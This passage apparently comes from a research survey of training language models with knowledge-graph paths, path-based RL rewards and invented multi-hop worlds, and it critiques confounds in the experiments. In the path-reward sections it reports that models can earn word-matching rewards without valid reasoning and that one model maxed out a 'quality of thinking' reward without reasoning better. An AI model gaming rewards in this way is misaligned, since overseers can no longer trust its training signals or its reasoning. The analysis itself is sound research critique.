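An extracted triple can also leave out information from the original text. In *Repair Before Reinforce*, Fonseka and Jha (2026) built graphs about diabetes and gastroparesis, a disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly. They wrote one set of questions from triples and paths alone. For a second set, they added supporting triples from the same passage, such as the symptoms that accompany a disease. The model trained on the second set did better on multi-hop questions about both diseases. The second set also contained more facts, so the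 comparison doesn't show whether the added context or the number of facts helped.

Fonseka and Jha then looked for one-hop questions that the model still got wrong and trained it further on the facts needed to answer them. It eventually answered every one-hop question in the validation set, partly because they had removed triples they judged faulty. Reinforcement learning worked better from the repaired model than from the unrepaired one, which suggests that missing single facts had been limiting the multi-hop answers. In the earlier experiment on film facts, by contrast, the model got much better at single facts but barely improved on multi-hop questions, though it didn't write out its steps.

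### The same teachers with and without paths

Zhang and colleagues started from 3,519 questions in ComplexWebQuestions, a set of multi-hop questions about Freebase. They had two teacher models, QwQ-32B and the much larger DeepSeek-R1, answer each question both from the question alone and when also given the shortest paths in Wikidata between the entities in the question and the correct answer.

The researchers kept only traces that reached the right answer, which left 3,434 written without paths and 3,886 written with them. They named the second set fs1. They fine-tuned eight models on each set and tested them without any graph on six sets of questions, 23,900 in all. The table gives each model's average over the six tests when it answers each question once. The "step by step" column shows the original model with an added instruction to reason before answering.

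| Model and parameters | Original | Step by step | Traces without paths | Traces with paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 13.9 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 10.8 | 14.8 | 15.3 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 22.0 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.0 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 22.9 | 23.5 | 26.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 28.2 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 35.9 | 36.3 | 36.0 | 34.7 |
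| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 39.0 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 41.8 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 42.0 |

Training on traces written without paths gave better results than training on traces written with them in 33 of the 48 combinations of model and test. Over all eight models, traces without paths raised the average from 26.8% to 28.8%. Traces with paths raised it to 28.0%, no more than instructing the models to reason step by step did without any training. The paths helped most often on ComplexWebQuestions, the source of the training questions.

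The paper presents fs1 as a success mainly because of a different measure, the chance that at least one of 16 answers to a question is right. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that chance rose by 6 to 14 points over the original model, not over the one trained on traces without paths. A user would still need a way to pick out the right answer, and the model's average with a single answer rose by only 0.2 points.

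The two sets of traces differ in more than the presence of a path, because the paths end at the correct answer and can give it away. One sample question asks for the region of the country that used the Ottoman lira. The path in the prompt runs from a man born in Istanbul, through Istanbul, to the Near East, and doesn't mention the lira or the Ottoman Empire. The teacher considers several regions and chooses the Near East because the clues point there. A student trained on this trace practises relying on a hint it won't have during the test.

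This may explain why giving the teachers paths raised the share of their traces with right answers from 51% to 67% but didn't make the traces better for training. Traces written with paths were also shorter, averaging 767 tokens instead of 990, so the students were trained on less reasoning per question.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the choice of teacher mattered by training one version of the 32-billion-parameter model on path-based traces from QwQ-32B alone and another on those from DeepSeek-R1 alone. Both versions answered about 45.5% of the questions in ComplexWebQuestions correctly. The researchers conclude that the paths, rather than a better teacher, produce the gain, but the result shows only that the two teachers were about equally useful. Both could have contributed a great deal, and only the comparison with traces written without paths tests what the graph added.

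### Model size and number of hops

In *Follow the Path*, the smallest models gained the most relative to their original scores. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 10.8% to 16.9% after training on path-based traces, and was the only model for which these traces gave the best score on all six tests. However, telling the original Qwen model to reason step by step raised its score to 14.8% without this training. SmolLM2, with 360 million parameters, gained only about one point and got worse on one test.

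Fine-tuning on path-based traces lowered the WebQSP score of every Qwen model with 1.5 billion or more parameters, by as much as nine points. The researchers suggest that larger models have stored more knowledge and need less guidance from paths. This could explain why the gain shrinks as models get larger, but not why scores fall.

The evidence on the number of hops comes from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. With 16 attempts per question, the 32-billion-parameter model trained on path-based traces gained less than its rivals on questions with one or two hops, and more on questions with three or more. The researchers counted hops by the number of Wikidata relations attached to a question, and assumed that questions with no relations needed more than three. Some of the questions classed as hardest may therefore just be missing from Wikidata. With a single attempt, the same model's score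 fell from 8.7% to 7.8%, while the score of the model trained on traces without paths rose to 9.4%.

### Explaining existing exam questions

*MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph to explain the answers to medical questions that people had already written. Neither the training questions nor the test questions come from the graph, which avoids a problem with ICD-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-4o picks out the medical terms in a question and its answer and matches them to PrimeKG, a public medical graph. A program finds the shortest paths between the matched terms, and GPT-4o discards the irrelevant paths and writes an explanation from the rest. As a check, GPT-4o then tries to answer the question using only the explanation. Of about 45,000 explanations, 32,682 passed.

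For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on explanations that GPT-4o had written without a graph for an earlier project, HuatuoGPT-o1. The averages cover eight medical test scores.

| Model and test | Original | Explanations without a graph | Explanations with a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, average | 45.8 | 49.9 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA | 58.7 | 70.2 | 68.4 |
| Mistral 7B, average | 36.1 | 42.1 | 44.7 |
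| Mistral 7B, MedQA | 48.2 | 59.9 | 58.7 |

Most of the improvement appeared without a graph. The graph-based set added another 1.3 points for Llama and 2.6 for Mistral, but both models did worse on MedQA with it. Almost half of Mistral's extra gain came from one test, the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam.

Even these small differences may not come from the graph. Both datasets use the same teacher, but the earlier one has about 20,000 questions, which differ from those in *MedReason*. *MedReason* also takes some of its questions from the training portions of the tests it reports results on, including Humanity's Last Exam, so its models may have had more relevant practice. Training on explanations that GPT-4o wrote for the same 32,682 questions without PrimeKG would show how much the graph adds.

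Doctors in seven specialties compared sample explanations from the two sets and preferred the graph-based ones in every specialty. The graph may therefore make explanations more accurate even if it adds little to the scores of models trained on them.

### Training without a teacher

Choi and colleagues generated all their training text without a teacher model, using a program that fills fixed templates with entities from a graph. The program collects paths that share a start, an end and a sequence of relations but pass through different entities. For example, several genes might link the same drug to the same disease. The resulting sentences are identical except for the names in the middle.

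The program then ranks these paths by adding up the scores of their entities. An entity scores higher if it occurs in many paths between the same two endpoints, and the path with the highest total becomes the preferred one. The other paths may be just as true, so the model learns to favour well-supported links over weaker ones rather than true statements over false ones.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred sentences made Qwen2.5-7B worse at answering questions about biology and medicine, chemistry, and computer science. Its score fell on eight of 11 question sets, and its average across all 11 dropped from 39.2% to 28.9%. Choi and colleagues blame the repeated templates, which leave most of each sentence unchanged from one example to the next. In the experiments on SNOMED CT, training directly on class links in a fixed format similarly lowered performance on medical questions.

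Their solution is to concentrate the training on the names that differ. For a preferred entity $e^+$ and a rejected one $e^-$ in the same position, the main part of the loss is

$$\left(r(e^+) - r(e^-) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

where $r(e)$ is how much training has raised the logarithm of the entity's probability, per word piece, compared with a fixed copy of the model. The loss is smallest when the preferred entity has gained more than the rejected one by a set margin, $1/2\beta$. Two further terms keep the preferred entity likely and preserve the template's wording.

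This method raised the average over the 11 tests to 49.5%, compared with 42.0% for ordinary fine-tuning on public data from the same fields. It used no teacher model, so the gain can't come from a stronger model's explanations. The same graph data lowered or raised scores by ten points, depending on the training method.

The choice of paths mattered too. On the five biomedical tests, the model averaged 59.3% when trained on paths chosen by the program's ranking and 42.8% when trained on paths picked at random, while the untrained model averaged 46.2%. Because the random paths also came from the real graph, this comparison shows that some true paths make better training data than others. It does not show whether false links, such as those in a shuffled graph, would do worse.

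However, the untrained model's scores in *KARMA* are suspiciously low, at 36.2% on MedQA and 51.1% on PubMedQA. Wu and colleagues measured 57.0% and 72.7% for the same model, also untrained. Those scores are higher than the 54.1% and 52.2% that *KARMA* reports after training. The two projects may have used different prompts or ways of extracting the model's answers. If so, part of the gain in *KARMA* may come from the model learning to answer in a format the test accepts, rather than from learning medical knowledge. A control trained on the same templates with shuffled graph links would help to settle this.

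### Small models and private rules

Training on a graph is easiest to justify when the graph holds facts that no general model could have learned. *Travel-Oriented Reasoning Large Language Model via Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs* (Kappagantula, Hassantabar and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph from the internal cancellation policies of the travel company Expedia. Its paths lead from a customer's problem, such as a broken television, through the steps an agent can take, to an outcome such as a refund. The researchers turned these paths into 2,764 training questions, each with one to three correct options, and fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on them.

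On 888 held-out questions from the same graph, the original model chose exactly the right options 22.4% of the time. Training on answers alone raised this to 66.0%, and training on traces that retell the path raised it to 82.4%. Almost three-quarters of the gain therefore came without any written reasoning, probably from learning the company's rules and the question format. The other 16 points combine the effects of training on traces and of reasoning during the test, because the model trained on traces could write out its steps before answering, while the model trained on answers had to respond immediately.

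These questions resemble planning more than most in this section do, since an agent's action can change which steps are possible next. But the model only has to pick the outcome from a list, not find a sequence of actions, and the researchers did not test it on any planning task outside the graph.

A graph can also help a small model without training it. In *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding*, Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras (2026) tested three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on short stories about families, asking how two people were related. The models answered between 8% and 16% of the questions correctly. Adding the correct family triples to the prompt raised the scores by at most five points, so missing facts were not the main obstacle. Scores rose to between 13% and 20% when the models received hints from a separate graph network,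 which worked out the relation from triples that a language model had extracted.

The models scored only 34% to 63% even when the hint was the correct answer. Their low scores are therefore partly due to trouble using information in the prompt, which adding facts to a graph would not fix.

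## Using a knowledge graph to reward reasoning steps

When reinforcement learning scores only a model's final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument. If the question is built from a path in a knowledge graph, the scoring program can also check the model's reasoning against that path, which lists the entities that a full chain of reasoning should include.

Kansal and Jha (2026) tested this idea in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*. They trained on questions from the pipeline of Dedhia and colleagues and tested on ICD-Bench, so the training and test questions come from the same medical graph.

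### Scoring a trace against a path

The path reward measures how many of the words in the path's entity names also appear in the model's reasoning trace:

$$R_{\text{path}} = \min\left(1.5,\ 1.2\,\frac{m}{n} + 0.3\,b\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of different words in the names of the path's entities, $m$ is how many of those words appear in the trace, and $b$ is 1 if $m$ is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. A right answer then adds 0.1 to the score, and a wrong answer subtracts 1. Another factor, omitted here, lowers the path reward for repetitive traces.

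For the question "Where does Clara's friend live?", the path contains the names Clara, Emil and Porto. The possible scores are:

| Names in the trace | Path reward | Total if the answer is right | Total if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| One | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Two | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| All three | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

A wrong answer outscores a right one if its path reward is more than 1.1 higher. For example, a wrong answer whose trace names everything on the path scores 0.5, compared with 0.1 for a right answer whose trace names nothing on it. Such cases should be rare, because a trace that reaches the right answer usually names some of the entities on the path.

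Kansal and Jha trained their model with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, but they sampled only two answers per question. With two answers, training pushes the model equally hard towards the better one whether its score is slightly or much higher. For example, scores of 0.5 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. Scores of 1.6 and −1 give the same advantages.

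### Results on longer paths

The main experiment compared two versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The researchers fine-tuned one on all 24,660 training questions, which have one to three hops. They fine-tuned the other on 19,660 of these and used the remaining 5,000 for reinforcement learning. On ICD-Bench, whose questions have two to five hops, the first version scored 75.95% and the second 83.62%. The gain was 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop questions, although neither length appeared in training.

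Kansal and Jha conclude that the path reward taught the model to combine facts. Two of their checks provide evidence against simple memorisation. Shuffling the wrong options lowered the score by only 1.2 points. The model also scored 82.0% on test questions that shared no triple with any training question, compared with 78.4% on those that shared a chain of three triples.

However, the number of hops may not measure how many steps a question needs. The model scored highest, 89.33%, on five-hop questions, which were the longest. They should have been the hardest if every hop were a step that could go wrong.

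One of the paper's sample questions shows how a model can skip most of a path. The question concerns a 17-year-old with bone cancer whose doctors want to improve her nutrition and muscle mass. Its five-hop path runs through brain tumours and the cancer drug hydroxycarbamide, and then through pregnancy and the steroid oxandrolone. Neither brain tumours nor hydroxycarbamide appears in the model's trace. The model still reaches the right answer, the risk of birth defects, using little more than the link between the steroid and pregnancy.

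The paper also compares the model with QwQ-Med-3, a 32-billion-parameter model by Dedhia and colleagues. With majority voting, the smaller model scored 2.5 points lower on the easiest questions, one to two points higher on medium questions, and 9.4 points higher on the hardest. But the hardest questions are defined as those that QwQ-32B, QwQ-Med-3's base model, usually got wrong. This favours any model built on a different base.

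### How much the path reward adds

The comparison between the two 14-billion-parameter versions can't separate the effect of the path reward from that of reinforcement learning in general. That would require a third version trained with a reward for right answers alone. Kansal and Jha ran this comparison on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Every version with reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model and trained on the same 5,000 questions.

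| Reward after fine-tuning | ICD-Bench |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.86% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
| Answer only (1 if right, 0 if wrong) | 79.46% |
| Answer only, with a heavy penalty (0.1 if right, −1 if wrong) | 79.54% |
| Path and answer with a heavy penalty | 82.20% |
| Path and plain answer reward | 68.03% |
| All rewards | 55.21% |

The best combination gained 11.3 points over fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with the heavy-penalty answer reward gained 8.7 points without using the path, so the path reward added 2.7 points at most. The graph also contributed to the other 8.7 points by supplying the questions and their answers.

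Even the 2.7 points are uncertain, because two of the other results are hard to reconcile. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, so only the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers matters. That difference is 1 with the plain answer reward and 1.1 with the heavy penalty. When the answer reward is used alone, the two versions give identical advantages, and their scores differed by only three questions out of 3,675.

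When the path reward is added, the two versions still rank almost every pair of answers the same way, disagreeing only if the wrong answer's path reward is higher by between 1 and 1.1. Yet one version scored 82.20% and the other 68.03%. Kansal and Jha credit the heavy penalty with the improvement, but under their own formulas it barely changes the training signal. Chance variation between training runs or another difference in the setup is a more likely cause. If such differences can change a score by 14 points, a gain of 2.7 points is weak evidence that the path reward helps.

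Experiments without fine-tuning point the other way. The researchers also applied reinforcement learning directly to the original 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 64.98%.

| Training questions | Answer reward | Answer and path rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.36% | 67.51% |
| 10,000 | 67.56% | 64.24% |
| 24,660 | 70.18% | 68.41% |

In five pairs of runs across both sets of experiments, the only intended change was adding the path reward, and the score fell in four of them. None of the models trained with the path reward beat fine-tuning alone. Kansal and Jha infer that a model has to learn a field's facts before a reward can teach it to combine them.

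It is also unclear why reinforcement learning without the path reward added 8.7 points. Three quite different rewards, including one that ignored whether the answer was right, produced scores between 79.29% and 79.54%. The gain may come from something they have in common, such as practice at finishing an answer in the required format. Training with a format-only reward, like the one Kabra and colleagues used, would test this.

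Another shared feature is that reinforcement learning updated all of the model's parameters, whereas the fine-tuning stage used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small number of added parameters. When the researchers limited reinforcement learning to LoRA, the score fell to 66.75%, lower than before reinforcement learning. A fairer baseline would be a model with all its parameters fine-tuned on the same 5,000 questions.

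The model trained with all the rewards did worse than the original model. One of the two additional rewards measured how many words a trace shared with an explanation by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other was meant to measure the quality of thinking, and it gave points for traces longer than 20 characters, for words such as "first" and "therefore", and for numbered lists. Kansal and Jha report that the model often earned all of these points without reasoning any better.

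### Why the path reward could help without checking the path

If the 2.7 points are real, one reason may be that the path reward breaks ties. With an answer reward alone, the model learns nothing from a question when its two answers are both right or both wrong. If the two answers were independent given the question, a model that answers 71% of questions correctly would produce such ties at least 59% of the time. The path reward usually gives the two traces different scores, so the model can learn from these questions too.

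Other scores could also break ties. One useful control would reward the model for repeating medical terms from the question and the correct option, which requires no graph. Another would have the model write more answers per question, which makes ties rarer. If either control worked as well as the path reward, the gain would not come from the graph's links.

### Matching words does not check reasoning

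On their project page, Kansal and Jha describe the absence of human graders as an advantage: "we just compare tokens." The comparison covers entity names but not the relations between them. All of these traces would therefore earn the full path reward of 1.5:

- Clara's friend is Emil, and Emil lives in Porto.
- Emil's friend is Porto, and Porto lives in Clara.
- Clara has never met Emil, and neither of them has been to Porto.

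Only the first is sound reasoning. The answer reward would penalise the others if they led to a wrong answer, but a model can reach the right option by a bad argument. The trace about the 17-year-old patient includes the false claim that she is not yet of childbearing age. This error bears directly on the question, but a count of matching names would not detect it.

Multiple-choice questions make it easier to earn the reward without finding the missing links, because the correct option is already in the prompt. For example, the path for the three-hop question about juvenile colonic polyposis in the previous section ends at "intracranial arteriovenous malformation", which is also the correct option. The names of the four entities on the path contain nine different words, and this option includes three of them. If each word counts as one token, a trace that merely mentions the option earns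 1.2 × 3/9 + 0.3 = 0.7, almost half the maximum. It gets the two-match bonus of 0.3 because both words can come from the same name. The model doesn't need to recognise the polyp disease or the condition that links it to the brain.

Word matching also misses correct reasoning that is worded differently, so a trace that uses an abbreviation or synonym for a disease gets no credit for it. The reward also gives no credit for a valid path other than the one the program selected.

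Still, once the model writes down a bridge entity, it has a shorter question left to answer. Rewarding the model for naming bridge entities therefore encourages a step that often helps, even though the reward doesn't depend on how the model uses them.

### Rewarding the path only after a right answer

Later projects changed the reward so that the trace earns points only when the answer is right. In the neuroscience project, Stephen and Jha gave a right answer 1 point plus a path reward of up to 0.8, and a wrong answer −1. They also subtracted up to 1 point for excessive length, because a model can raise its path reward by writing so much that it mentions the right words by accident. Even with the full length penalty, a right answer scores higher than any wrong one.

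Their 14-billion-parameter model averaged 78.1% on three- to five-hop questions before training, 87.3% after fine-tuning and 89.5% after reinforcement learning on 5,000 two-hop questions. Reinforcement learning added 2.0 points at three hops, 1.6 at four and 3.2 at five. Each length had 1,000 questions, so these gains are 16 to 32 more correct answers. Stephen and Jha attribute the gains to the path reward, but they did not train a model with the answer reward alone.

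The paper also presents a sample trace as evidence that the model follows the graph, and describes it as moving from local nerve cells called interneurons, through the cerebellum, to voluntary movement. But the printed trace mentions neither interneurons nor the cerebellum. It rules out three of the options and chooses the fourth. The model's common errors, according to the paper, include traces that name the right entities but the wrong relation between them, such as "inhibits" instead of "modulates". The path reward cannot discourage this error directly, because it ignores relations.

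The largest reported gain comes from chemistry. In *One Hop Closer to Chemistry Superintelligence*, Behl (2026) built a graph with 90,470 links from ChEBI, an ontology of chemicals that matter in biology. Behl fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on one- and two-hop questions and tested it on 13,499 three-hop questions. The model's score rose from 38.8% to 52.1% after fine-tuning, and to 70.4% after reinforcement learning with path and answer rewards. This is strong evidence that the whole procedure improves performance on longer paths from the same graph. Because the two rewards were used together, the result doesn't show how much the path reward contributed.

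### Adding context and repairing missing facts

Fonseka and Jha asked whether reinforcement learning works better when the model already knows the individual facts. Before any reinforcement learning, adding supporting triples to the one-hop training questions raised their models' scores on three- to five-hop questions about diabetes and gastroparesis by 1.5 to 3.8 points.

They then repaired each model in several steps:

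1. The model answers a new one-hop question about every triple.
2. A second language model reviews each wrong answer and decides whether the triple is false, the question is faulty, or the model lacks the fact.
3. The researchers remove false triples, rewrite faulty questions, and train the model on extra questions about missing facts. A fact the model keeps getting wrong receives up to seven new questions per round.
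4. After three failed attempts to teach a fact, another language model decides whether to remove it from the test.

After nine or ten rounds, every model scored 100% on the questions that remained. For the gastroparesis model with added context, 96 of the original 6,018 questions had been removed by then. The reviewing model classified 47 of those as being about valid facts that the gastroparesis model had failed to learn, so its 100% score does not mean it had learned the whole graph.

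The researchers applied reinforcement learning to the models both before and after repair, using one- and two-hop questions. The table shows the results for gastroparesis on questions written only from paths.

| Training | Three hops | Four hops | Five hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 89.1% | 87.0% |
| Triples alone | 95.3% | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| Triples with context | 97.3% | 93.6% | 92.0% |
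| Context, then reinforcement learning | 97.8% | 94.4% | 92.1% |
| Context, then repair | 97.4% | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Context, repair, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |

Reinforcement learning added less than a point before repair and between 1.5 and 2.1 points afterward. The same pattern appeared for diabetes and for models trained without context. There were 8,000 test questions of each length, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the difference.

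Fonseka and Jha attribute this to missing facts, arguing that each one breaks every chain that depends on it. But repair alone raised the scores in the table by only about 0.1 points. If missing facts had been breaking many chains, supplying them should have helped immediately. The repaired models had also trained for many more rounds. A control with the same number of extra questions about randomly chosen facts would show whether the repairs themselves mattered.

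The path reward probably dominated this stage of training. The model wrote two answers per question, and it already answered about 96% of one-hop questions correctly before repair. Most pairs therefore probably contained two right answers, whose rewards differed only by how many words from the path each trace included. The results suggest that this kind of training does little harm and may help, but they don't show that it works better than using the answer reward alone, because no run tested that.

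### Training models to judge paths

Another approach is to train a language model to judge whether a path is relevant to a patient. Researchers hope that judging a path is easier than finding one, and that learning to judge paths will also improve the model's diagnoses. Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Brittleness and Promise*, using notes on intensive-care patients and a medical graph based on UMLS. In the main task, a model reads a patient's note and ten paths of up to two hops, then picks the valid one. A path counts as valid if it leads from a concept in the note to one of the patient's recorded diagnoses.

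The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as judges in many ways, then had the best judges write diagnoses from new notes. The table compares the best judge trained from each model with the untrained model and with a version trained directly on diagnoses. All scores are out of 100 and measure how closely the model's wording matches the reference answer.

| Model | Judging paths, untrained | Judging paths, best judge | Diagnosis, untrained | Diagnosis, best judge | Diagnosis, trained directly |
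|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18.8 | 85.0 | 21.1 | 13.0 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3 | 4.7 | 76.9 | 5.7 | 15.9 | 22.2 |
| Gemma | 26.1 | 84.4 | 22.5 | 22.2 | 20.7 |

All three models became much better at judging paths, but only Qwen3 became better at diagnosis. Its untrained score was so low that it may have learned only to give answers in the expected form. Qwen2.5 became the best judge but lost more than a third of its diagnosis score. A weaker Qwen2.5 judge, made by averaging the parameters of two trained models, scored 21.7 on diagnosis, about the same as the untrained model.

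Results on diagnosis questions from MedQA were somewhat better. The best version of Qwen2.5 rose from 63.7% to 64.9%, a difference of three questions. Qwen3 rose from 44.2% to 57.0%, and Gemma from 31.1% to 43.4%, though direct training on MedQA raised Gemma to 50.6%.

The scoring may be part of the problem. In a related task, a model had to predict the next entity on a path. It answered "Hyperkalemia", the usual medical term for too much potassium in the blood, but this counted as wrong because the graph uses "K excess". The scoring can't explain why Qwen2.5 got worse at diagnosis, though, since the same measure applied before and after training. Khatwani and colleagues also found that models trained on one path task often did worse than untrained models on another, which suggests that the trained models had mostly learned each task's format.

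Kansal and Jha reply that these models lacked training that builds up from single facts to longer chains, and that their own method overcomes the problem. But Khatwani and colleagues trained models to choose among given paths, while Kansal and Jha trained a model to write its own reasoning and used the paths only for scoring. They tested it only on ICD-Bench, whose questions come from the training graph. Their reply remains a hypothesis because they did not test diagnosis from real patient notes, where the earlier models failed.

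### Checking relations and testing on patient records

A reward can check more than names. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Lung-R1*, trained models to diagnose lung disease with a graph of 164,308 links between diseases, symptoms, test results and treatments. Their reward combines three scores:

$$R = \lambda_1 \frac{s}{5} + \lambda_2 \frac{N_{\text{supported}} + 0.5\,N_{\text{partial}}}{N_{\text{claims}}} + \lambda_3 \frac{N_{\text{valid}}}{N_{\text{steps}}}$$

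Here $s$ is the diagnosis score, from 0 to 5, and the $\lambda$ values are fixed weights. The middle term is the share of the trace's medical claims that the graph supports, with half credit for partial support. The last term is the share of reasoning steps that use a valid type of relation in the right direction. A trace that reverses a link or invents a relation would lose points, even if it names the right entities.

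This is closer to checking the reasoning, but it has its own weaknesses. Extracting claims from free text is more error-prone than matching words. A true claim that is missing from the graph counts as unsupported. Because the last two terms are shares, a model can also score well by making a few safe claims, whereas Kansal and Jha's reward encourages it to mention as much as possible. A trace whose links are all valid can still support the wrong diagnosis, since many lung diseases cause a cough.

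Zeng and colleagues tested their 14-billion-parameter model on 300 real patient records, a harder test than questions generated from the training graph. It scored 4.36 out of 5 for diagnosis, 0.15 points more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next-best system. However, the model had also been fine-tuned on 3,569 other patient records with their diagnoses, so its lead over general-purpose models combines the effects of the reward, the graph-based explanations and practice at the same task.

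## Practising multi-hop questions about invented worlds

The models in the last section trained on questions built from real facts, so learning those facts could explain much of their improvement. Kabra and colleagues ruled this out by training models on invented people and puzzles, then testing them on questions about the real world. Programs generate all the questions and answers, so the gains can't come from a stronger model's explanations either. The remaining possible explanations are practice with the format, relational structure, and practice at reasoning in general.

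### Four kinds of invented problem

The researchers generated 10,000 training questions of each of four kinds.

| Generator | What the prompt contains | What the model has to find | Size of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomWiki | Articles about 25 people | Everyone who fits a description, or a fact about them | 1 to 9 hops |
| Family relationships | A short account of a family | How two members are related | 3 to 20 people |
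| Knights and knaves | Statements by truth-tellers and liars | Who is which | 2 to 6 people |
| GSM-Infinite | An arithmetic word problem | A number | 2 to 20 operations |

*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to a knowledge graph. Its program creates family trees, links random pairs of people as friends, and gives everyone a name, a birth date, a job and a hobby. Templates turn these facts into one short article per person. When the researchers had a language model write the articles instead, it made factual errors.

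The program writes questions with a small grammar, whose core is:

$$S \to \text{Who is } R\,? \qquad R \to \text{the (relation) of } R' \qquad R' \to R \ \text{ or a name}$$

Each time the program replaces $R'$ with another $R$, the question gains a hop. For Clara's family, it could produce "Who is the friend of the child of Boris?" It also writes a matching query in Prolog, a programming language for logic:

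$$\text{child}(\text{Boris}, X),\ \text{friend}(X, Y)$$

Prolog searches for every $X$ and $Y$ that satisfy both conditions and finds Clara and Emil. Unlike Freebase, an invented world has no missing facts.

Gong and colleagues designed PhantomWiki as a test for which a program can generate a new world each time, so no model can have memorised the answers. Scores fell as questions required more steps and as worlds grew. Even when it wrote out its reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 50.7 out of 100 in worlds of 50 people and 41.0 in worlds of 500.

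Some relations take more than one step to work out. For example, finding a person's nephew takes two, because the articles mention only close relatives such as siblings and sons. Kabra and colleagues excluded questions that use such relations or require counting, so a five-hop question requires information from exactly five articles.

In the family problems, the model must work out how two named people are related, whereas in PhantomWiki it must find the person who has a given relation to someone. For example, it might read about Clara's parents and grandparents and have to answer that Felix is her grandfather.

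Knights-and-knaves problems involve no chain of relations. Suppose Anton says "Boris is a liar" and Boris says "We both tell the truth." If Boris were truthful, Anton would be too, but then Boris would be a liar. So Boris is lying, and Anton's statement is true.

GSM-Infinite's problems do have a chain structure, although they contain no people or relations either. In one example, Riverton City has three elementary schools. Clearwater Bay has two elementary schools, as many private middle schools as Riverton City has elementary schools, and as many public high schools as private middle schools. To find that Clearwater Bay has eight schools in total, a model has to work out the number of middle schools before the number of high schools, much as it has to identify Emil before it can say where he lives.

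### Training and test questions

Kabra and colleagues trained four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters: two versions of Qwen3, one of Qwen2.5, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning. They used GRPO, usually with 16 answers per question, and went through each set of 10,000 questions once. The prompt contained all the necessary information and a few worked examples.

On three of the four kinds of problem, an answer earned 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. PhantomWiki questions can have several right answers, so the reward there was the F1 score:

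$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the model's answers that are right, and $R$ is the share of the right answers that the model gives. For the question "Who is a parent of Clara?", the right answers are Boris and Dora. A model that names only Boris has $P = 1$ and $R = 0.5$, so its score is 0.67.

The researchers then tested the models on 500 questions from each of five sets. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA contain two-hop questions about Wikipedia, and MuSiQue has questions with two to four hops. CofCA consists of questions from those three sets, rewritten so that real-world knowledge no longer helps. The last set is the real-name version of SynthWorlds by Gu and colleagues, and its questions have two to six hops. Each prompt included the paragraphs needed to answer the question, mixed with irrelevant ones. The scores below are F1 out of 100, which gives partial credit for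 answers that share words with the correct one.

### Transfer from each generator

Kabra and colleagues report that all four kinds of training improved scores on all five tests, and that the smallest models gained the most. Better recall of Wikipedia can't fully explain the gains, because they extended to CofCA. Training on knights-and-knaves problems also helped, so a model can get better at multi-hop questions without practising on a graph of people or things.

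The kind of training problem still mattered. Training on PhantomWiki raised the scores of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, by 56% to 131%, depending on the test. Its HotpotQA score, originally 35.7, would therefore have risen to at least about 56. Training on GSM-Infinite's arithmetic problems raised that score to 47.9, a gain at most about three-fifths as large.

This difference may come from the prompts rather than from the relations between people. Like the tests, PhantomWiki gives the model many articles, most of them irrelevant to the question. The researchers allowed 6,000 tokens for a PhantomWiki or HotpotQA prompt but 2,048 for an arithmetic one, and they generated the arithmetic problems without irrelevant facts. A model trained on PhantomWiki therefore practises finding a relevant sentence in a long prompt, which would help on HotpotQA even if the model learned nothing about chaining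 facts.

PhantomWiki also differed from the arithmetic problems in giving partial credit, which makes a model's answers less likely to get the same score. As a result, 10,000 PhantomWiki questions may provide more training than 10,000 arithmetic problems.

Training a model on the same articles with only one-hop questions would be a better control than shuffling the graph. Shuffling is useful when the facts are real, but PhantomWiki's friendships are already random, so it would just produce another invented world. If the one-hop model gained as much on HotpotQA as a model trained on longer chains, the benefit would come from finding facts in the prompt rather than from combining them.

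### Rewarding only the format

The models had to put their final answer between two markers, and an untrained model might lose points by leaving them out. To measure this effect, Kabra and colleagues trained each model for 3,000 steps, rewarding it only for using the markers. The table shows scores before and after this training.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
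| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 36 → 38 | 37 → 34 | 14 → 13 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 59 → 64 | 64 → 67 | 34 → 35 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 4 billion | 48 → 47 | 66 → 48 | 27 → 26 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 2 → 43 | 14 → 30 | 4 → 20 |

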